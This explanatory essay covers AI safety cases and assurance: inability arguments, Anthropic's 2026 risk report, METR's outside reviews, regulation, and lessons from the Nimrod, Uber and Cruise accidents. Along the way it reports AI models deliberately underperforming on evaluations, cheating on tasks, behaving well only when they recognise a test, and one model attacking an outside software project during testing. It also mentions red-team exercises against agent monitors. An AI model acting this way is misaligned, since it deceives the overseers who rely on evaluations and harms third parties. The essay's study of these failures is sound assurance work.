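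SMIRK's training images, verification images and system tests all came from one simulator, so anything the simulator leaves out is missing from all three. Relying on one simulator is a real risk, because Borg and colleagues had found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. A safety case should therefore record where each piece of evidence came from, so that reviewers can see which pieces a single flaw would undermine.

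### Language models as authors and critics

A full safety case takes a lot of work. Even a system as limited as SMIRK needed 34 documents, data sets and other items, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the writing. In 2025 Odu, Belle and colleagues reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in argument templates to produce cases that followed the required pattern. The models sometimes mishandled the relationships between the parts and did worse than human experts, so the researchers recommended using them only with human help. Both models are now far behind the best available, so the finding is a poor guide to what current models can do.

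Drafting may be the riskier use. A template already supplies most of the wording of a sound argument, and a model can fill in the rest fluently even when the evidence is weak. Reviewers would then have more to read and fewer of the gaps that alert them to a problem.

Using models to look for flaws in a safety case seems more promising, because a false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, whereas a false reassurance could lead to a death. Gohar and colleagues tried this in 2024 on cases for two systems, and the models found both defeaters that people had already identified and plausible new ones. Measuring how many serious defeaters a model misses would be more informative. Researchers could estimate this by planting errors in published cases, such as a limit that changes between the requirement and the result, and counting how many the model misses.

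A model working only from the documents could detect that kind of inconsistency, but it could not detect that a simulator's pedestrians look different from real ones unless someone had collected images of both. If the same model also wrote the case, its approval would add little, because the review could repeat the errors made in the writing, just as a second test in a flawed simulator can repeat the errors of the first.

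## Assurance of general-purpose AI models

The safety case for SMIRK covers one kind of road, clear daylight and a single task. Nobody can set such limits for a general-purpose model like Claude or GPT-6, because its developer sells it for tasks that customers have not yet thought of. One customer may use it to draft a school newsletter while another uses it to search a bank's code for security flaws. The developer therefore cannot state fixed operating conditions and, before release, has no operational profile for weighting the test results.

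Usage records could later supply a profile, but usage changes with every new ability, and some users deliberately look for requests that get past the safeguards, whereas pedestrians do not look for weaknesses in the shuttle's camera. A low average failure rate gives little assurance against an attacker who sends only the requests most likely to succeed. The model's own behaviour is also a hazard, as in July 2026, when Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during a test.

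Assessors also have little time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its findings on Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and had reported on two more new Claude models by 22 September. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that build products on someone else's model may get no warning of a new version. It attributes much of the difficulty to training, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it.

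### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

In 2024 the simplest argument for releasing a model was that it lacked the ability to do serious damage. Goemans and colleagues published a template for this argument that year, as part of the UK AI Security Institute's work on safety cases. It concerns cyberattacks, and its logic comes down to four premises:

1. The developer has identified every realistic route by which the model could contribute to a serious attack.
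2. For each route there is a proxy task, such as breaking into a practice network, that any model capable of the real attack could also do.
3. The tests draw out the best performance that an attacker could get from the model.
4. The model fails the proxy tasks.

If all four premises are true, the model cannot contribute much to a serious attack. If the tests draw out less than the model can do, the third premise is false. The recorded failures are still accurate, and the routes and tasks may be well chosen, but the failures no longer show what the model cannot do. The argument therefore no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true.

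Tests that slightly underestimate how well a model performs each step of an attack can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the model completes each one 60 per cent of the time with the testers' tools. It completes the whole attack in about 8 per cent of attempts. If a criminal with better tools can raise the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the whole attack in about 59 per cent of attempts. Such tools may also appear months after the model's release, even if the model has not changed.

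Tests can underestimate what a model can do because the testers used poor tools or too little computing time, because the model refused a task it could have done, or because it deliberately did badly. METR tried to rule out some of these causes when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught it cheating on many tasks. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, although they came from the model's developer.

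The larger problem is that models now pass the tests. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. A judgement based on weaknesses that testers happened to see is much less secure than one based on a failed proxy task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

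Developers therefore now accept that a model could do harm and argue instead that safeguards will stop people from misusing it, that the model is not inclined to cause harm itself, and that monitoring would catch it if it tried. These arguments need more evidence than the argument that a model is incapable of harm. For example, a developer does not need to show that a filter works if the model cannot design a weapon, but once it can, the developer has to show that the filter is effective, is switched on and covers every product.

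### Three attempts at a better safety case

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues at the University of York, where AMLAS originated, proposed that safety cases be balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced case weighs safety against concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical argument to the social and ethical ones so that a reader can trace each decision. A grounded case keeps established safety practices, such as judging risk in a particular context. This approach is a useful corrective to cases that consider only the model, but it requires a great deal of work, which a developer would have to revise every few months.

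Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in AI safety cases and supply reusable templates and patterns for combining them. One pattern deals with tasks that have no agreed right answer. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where two competent officials might rank the same bids differently. The developer can argue that the system adds no risk compared with the existing process. As with medical devices, a system could pass this comparison while repeating any fault in the existing process, such as a bias against small firms.

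In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases proposed for frontier models, judging them by the standards of older industries. Their main objection is that these cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. Under most frontier proposals, developers search a finished model for dangerous behaviour and argue for release if they find none. By the reasoning in the section on falsification, the quality of that search limits the strength of the case.

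Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis weak. One influential framework defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee losses on that scale, and who decides. They also object that the cyber template bases its claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. They warn that developers could produce "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

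Much of this is convincing, but the engine comparison is limited because engine designers know which choices make a blade stronger, while AI developers do not yet know which training choices reliably prevent a model from deceiving people. The early part of the developers' case would therefore contain less evidence than Feakins and colleagues might hope. Developers could still record the decisions they do understand, such as how much material about weapons they removed from the training data.

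Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case, which starts from the goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". For two dangers, deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. Their evidence comes from published research and concerns no particular product, so the sketch does not show whether anyone could complete such a case for a real model.

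They also leave open a hard question about acceptable risk. If an outcome counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability of it gives an infinite risk. They suggest that the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable eases the problem, because a developer may stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the possible loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so the rule never permits a release unless someone first puts a finite value on the loss.

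### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A few developers now publish something close to a safety case. Anthropic released a practice version in October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misaligned actions to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the latest full version, its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), in August. It covers February to July and includes an unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes this model as apparently more powerful than Mythos.

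The part on misalignment has eight main claims. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in most situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in some.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
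| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The analysis of threats is sufficient | Yes |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

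Only the first of these is an inability argument. The weakest judgement in the table is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against unknown pervasive misalignment, so for that danger the case relies mostly on the misalignment not existing. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. It concludes from each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

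That step is valid only if the four lines of evidence can fail independently. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an assessor initially puts the probability of the misalignment at 20 per cent, and each line of evidence is three times as likely if the misalignment is absent as if it is present. Four independent lines would reduce the probability to about 0.3 per cent. If they share a blind spot and together provide only as much evidence as one, it falls to about 8 per cent. With safeguards that work 60 per cent of the time, the chance that the misalignment exists and gets past them is about 0.1 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. A shared blind spot is quite possible, since models that behave well whenever they recognise a test could have misled assessors of both the earlier and the current models.

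Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks. It also acknowledges that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Few companies in any industry publish such a list of limitations. The document also includes a review by Claude, though an assessor should give little weight to a model's opinion of models in its own family.

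Safeguards against misuse need continuing checks. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, nobody noticed that the safety argument relied on a control that was partly missing.

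In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed but criticises it for leaving cyberattacks out of its core threats. The omission is odd because Anthropic had cited cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. It fits the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that developers choose which hazards to assess without any agreed method.

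### A claim of "not yet by a factor of 2"

The same document covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Faster research leaves less time to test each model, and each generation may help to build the next. METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), models had reached the top of Anthropic's tests, so the February report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR doubted that such surveys give well-calibrated answers, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before research was fully automated. METR's original review (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

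By August Anthropic had revised its threshold and had to assess whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. It said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

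The public sentence is consistent with that estimate but omits the uncertainty. If the standard deviation around 1.97 were 0.3, a modest figure chosen for illustration, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be 46 per cent. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower this somewhat. Even so, readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR found that the report had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

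In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

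METR published its own measurement at the same time. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9. This ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI.

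In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. The gap between this figure and the estimate of 2 times is a good reason to distrust a case based on a staff survey.

The verdict on the July models came almost four months after the date it concerned, and by then METR had already evaluated two newer models. An outside review this late can correct the record and improve the next report, but it cannot affect the decision to use the models it describes.

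### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors depend on the company for access, and often for permission to publish. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the internal report to work from when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and they call their review relatively lightweight. The terms have since improved:

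| METR's work | Evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mainly company information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, with 10 working days of limited testing | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | 11 weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact, and did so heavily |
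| Embedded team, announced in October | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require some redactions |

Six METR employees are embedded at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot block their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. It names two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

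OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors with hands-on access to a system can gather evidence that they could not get from reading a report. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in which assessors spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. These findings are directly relevant to any claim that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, although they do not measure how often the monitoring fails.

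Redactions are the main weakness of these arrangements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and to disclose where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the details could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing them might increase the risk under study. However, the redactions also mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

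A second assessor with the same unredacted evidence could test that judgement without making anything public. A government could too, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What governments require

In the United States, outside assessment is becoming an expectation, though not a legal duty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls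 are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce those risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, which amounts to a short safety case, and must generally involve independent evaluators.

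California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which release-day tests would miss. The Act prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

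California does not require an outside audit or set a maximum level of risk. Each developer writes its own thresholds and can revise them, as Anthropic did for automated research between its February and August reports.

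## Whether assurance processes prevent harm

California's law, like the aviation rule and Britain's nuclear safety cases, is based on the assumption that an organisation will cause less harm if it has to examine its own risks. To test this, researchers would have to compare accident rates with and without the process, but the worst accidents are too rare for that. A trial with two equal groups would need roughly 640 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction. Airlines worldwide usually have fewer than 20 fatal accidents a year, so a trial that enrolled all of them would take more than 30 years. The available evidence comes instead from inquiries into single accidents, comparisons of more common injuries, and studies of how people write and review safety cases.

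### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. Both the pipe and the refuelling equipment came from decades-old design changes. Eighteen months before the crash, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified the danger.

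Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left this way. The ministry's project team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading the reports.

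Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, so information about the hazards was available. The main problem was that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. A good 30-year record is weak evidence of future safety, particularly for an ageing aircraft that the air force was using more heavily.

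Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, since the hazard was already on BAE's list and only needed proper analysis. But this reasoning supports careful analysis in any format, and a good hazard log might have prevented it too.

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The military's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the review, and the nuclear regulator ONR gives its inspectors a similar list. These changes to guidance are sensible, but nobody has measured whether they prevent accidents.

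### Uber's cameras and Cruise's video

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. The software also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, although Uber trained its human operators for this.

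Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Uber's replacement system delayed hard braking by one second to give the operator time to react, and did not brake fully if a crash had become unavoidable. Safety therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone.

Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Under the aviation rule, this pattern should have led Uber to ask whether an attentive operator was an effective risk control, since people are known to be bad at watching automation that seldom fails. Instead, in the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The NTSB found that safety assurance at Uber was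 "sporadically implemented". No one there had the sole job of assessing the risk of testing on public roads.

Regular checks need not have taken much of a supervisor's time. If an operator uses a phone on half of all trips and a supervisor watches a random 5 per cent of the recordings, the supervisor has about a 64 per cent chance of catching that operator within 40 trips.

At Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, the failure came later in the process. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic after a crash was meant to reduce risk, but in this case it injured the pedestrian further.

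Cruise had video of the dragging within hours. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff played the video for them, sometimes over a faulty connection, but did not point out the dragging. The driverless cars stayed on California's roads until the state suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

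| Step | Nimrod | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Past leaks and a burst duct were on record | Cameras filmed the operators | The car recorded the dragging |
| Analysing | **Failed:** many hazards left open | **Failed:** supervisors rarely watched the recordings | Staff knew what had happened within a day |
| Assessing | **Failed:** fire hazard rated "tolerable" | **Failed:** no review of whether one operator was enough | **Failed:** the company did not treat the dragging as a reason to stop |
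| Acting | **Failed:** aircraft flew on unmodified | **Failed:** crew cut from two to one | **Failed:** cars kept running, and regulators did not get a plain account |

In all three cases the organisation had the warning and did not use it properly. This is useful to know because the obvious response to an accident is to demand more data. But inquiries start only after something has gone wrong, so they do not record the fires and crashes that assurance prevented. Where every aircraft must have a safety case, every aircraft that crashes will have had one, however many crashes safety cases have prevented. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

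### Accident rates with and without a safety management system

Most of the statistical evidence concerns ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. In 2007 Lynda Robson and colleagues at Canada's Institute for Work & Health reviewed research on occupational safety management systems. They found 13 studies of adequate quality and rated only one of them highly. The results were mostly favourable and none was negative, but the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems. Studies that find no benefit are also less likely to be published.

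Matthew Thomas reached a similar view in 2012, when he reviewed 37 relevant papers for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Some reported lower accident rates in organisations with certified safety management systems, but their findings differed on which parts of the systems mattered. Aviation itself provides little evidence. American airlines had until March 2018 to put such a system in place, but no US passenger airline had suffered a fatal crash in the previous nine years, so the record could hardly improve.

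The main confounding factor is that safer companies may be more willing to seek certification. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel addressed this in 2024, using American injury records and data on OHSAS 18001, an international standard for safety management. Companies that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, and certification then reduced their injuries and illnesses by about a further 20 per cent. If certified companies start at 4 injuries per 100 workers and others at 5 (invented figures), a 20 per cent reduction brings the first group to 3.2. Someone who compared the two groups only after certification would overestimate its effect as a 36 per cent reduction.

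Better evidence comes from California, where the state safety regulator picked some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent at the inspected workplaces, compared with similar ones that the regulator could have picked but did not. Random selection largely removes the confounding. However, the inspectors could impose fines, so the study is evidence for outside checks with penalties and provides little evidence about a company's internal assurance.

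It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The panel that later reviewed BP's American refineries found that the company had mistakenly taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using the number of minor complaints about a chatbot to judge the risk of a catastrophic failure.

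### What people have measured about safety cases

The most direct attempt to establish whether safety cases work is a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. It lists seven claims that supporters make, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make it clearer who is responsible for what. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, point out that the report's evidence came entirely from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Such evidence can show that people who use safety cases often value them, but not that the systems are safer. Habli and colleagues call the evidence "weak", even though they work at York, where much of the method originated.

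Interviews reveal more about what happens in practice. The nine practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found safety cases helpful for communicating across disciplines, but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked 19 practitioners how they judge whether a case deserves confidence. Most relied on peer review, checklists and looking for defeaters, and distrusted numerical methods. These are small groups of people who chose to work with safety cases, so their approval is weak evidence of what engineers who avoid them think.

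There is little evidence on whether the diagrams help. Heavner and Holloway (2017), also at NASA, note that people who are not graphically inclined can find them hard to read, and propose a table and a structured text as alternatives. Graydon (2015) raises a similar concern about writing arguments in formal logic, which could eliminate some errors but leave fewer people able to check the rest. The planted-error test suggested earlier for language models could be adapted to settle much of this cheaply, by having different people review the same flawed case in each format. Greenwell and colleagues (2006) showed that real safety arguments contain fallacies, but that does not establish how often an ordinary reviewer would miss them.

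Measuring actual safety is harder. Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that existing software standards require. The study would first measure how well engineers understood how their software could contribute to a hazard, then count safety events over five years. They doubt that anyone would pay for it. They suspect that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but might help with an aircraft that taxis itself, where both the problem and the solution are new. If that is right, safety cases could be more useful for AI than their record elsewhere suggests.

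They also suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their system better. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, one of the originators of Assurance 2.0, distinguishes between producing good cases because of the struggle and producing them despite it. If the struggle helps, having a language model write the case would still produce the document but remove the benefit. Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined proposals to use language models for this work in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz". A convincing study would have to test the engineers as well as the text, for instance by asking both those who wrote a case themselves and those who edited a model's draft to predict how the system would fail.

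### Does arguing for safety make people miss danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases can do harm. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it is not. She would rather engineers tried to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. Habli and colleagues reject some common criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development, but consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible.

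The Nimrod accident suggests that the form of a safety case can contribute to harm, because everyone involved started from the belief that the aircraft was safe. But the ministry was also cutting costs and reorganising, and some of the work was careless, so this one accident cannot show how much of the blame belongs to the form of the document.

A similar dispute has begun over AI. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of the method as its designers intended it, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will do under pressure to release a model.

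One remedy is independent review. The Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser, so a reviewer also needs the time, knowledge and will to disagree. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave said he was a great believer in having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room. He had also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change what their writers look for. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

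An explicit search for defeaters comes closer to what Leveson wants, and the idea behind it has some experimental support. In 1984 the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if its results had pointed the other way made them noticeably less biased, while telling them to be fair did little. But these were students reading about a public controversy, and the technique may work less well on an engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date. A team can also fill a defeater log with objections it already knows how to answer.

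Prescriptive standards also limit the problem, by specifying the evidence in advance so that a developer cannot present only the favourable part. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Leveson admires, combines detailed requirements for submarines with independent audits. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20. The difference is too large to be chance, although better submarines and training must account for part of it.

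Nobody yet knows enough to write equally detailed requirements for AI. Standards can also create what Haddon-Cave called the "false comfort" of compliance, when people attend to the rules and stop thinking about the danger. Using both standards and safety cases seems wiser than choosing between them. A standard can set the minimum tests and the format of the results, and the safety case can address whatever is specific to the system.

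### Cost, and who pays the assessor

Safety cases use money and engineers' time that could go to other safety work. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The failed Nimrod case took almost four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for its successor exceeded £3 million. Either sum would be worth spending to save an aircraft and its crew, but the failed case made people more confident without making them safer. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation that runs the equipment.

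The assessor's incentives may matter more than the length of the document. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and published the results in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also reduced their pollution.

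The experiment changed several things at once, so its results do not separate the effect of the source of the money from that of the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developers. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers randomly assigned changes to an assurance process and found that the changes reduced harm.

An assessor can be severely critical of the company that pays it. Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's leaders for poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

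The American AI companies that have promised to bring in outside auditors by the end of 2026 are to hire the auditors themselves, much as the Gujarati factories did. Embedded assessors, such as METR's team at Anthropic, also depend on the company to let them in. Randomly assigning auditors to companies would be difficult while so few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models. It would be easier to have each company pay into a fund that a regulator controls, and to have a second assessor repeat a random sample of the first one's tests.
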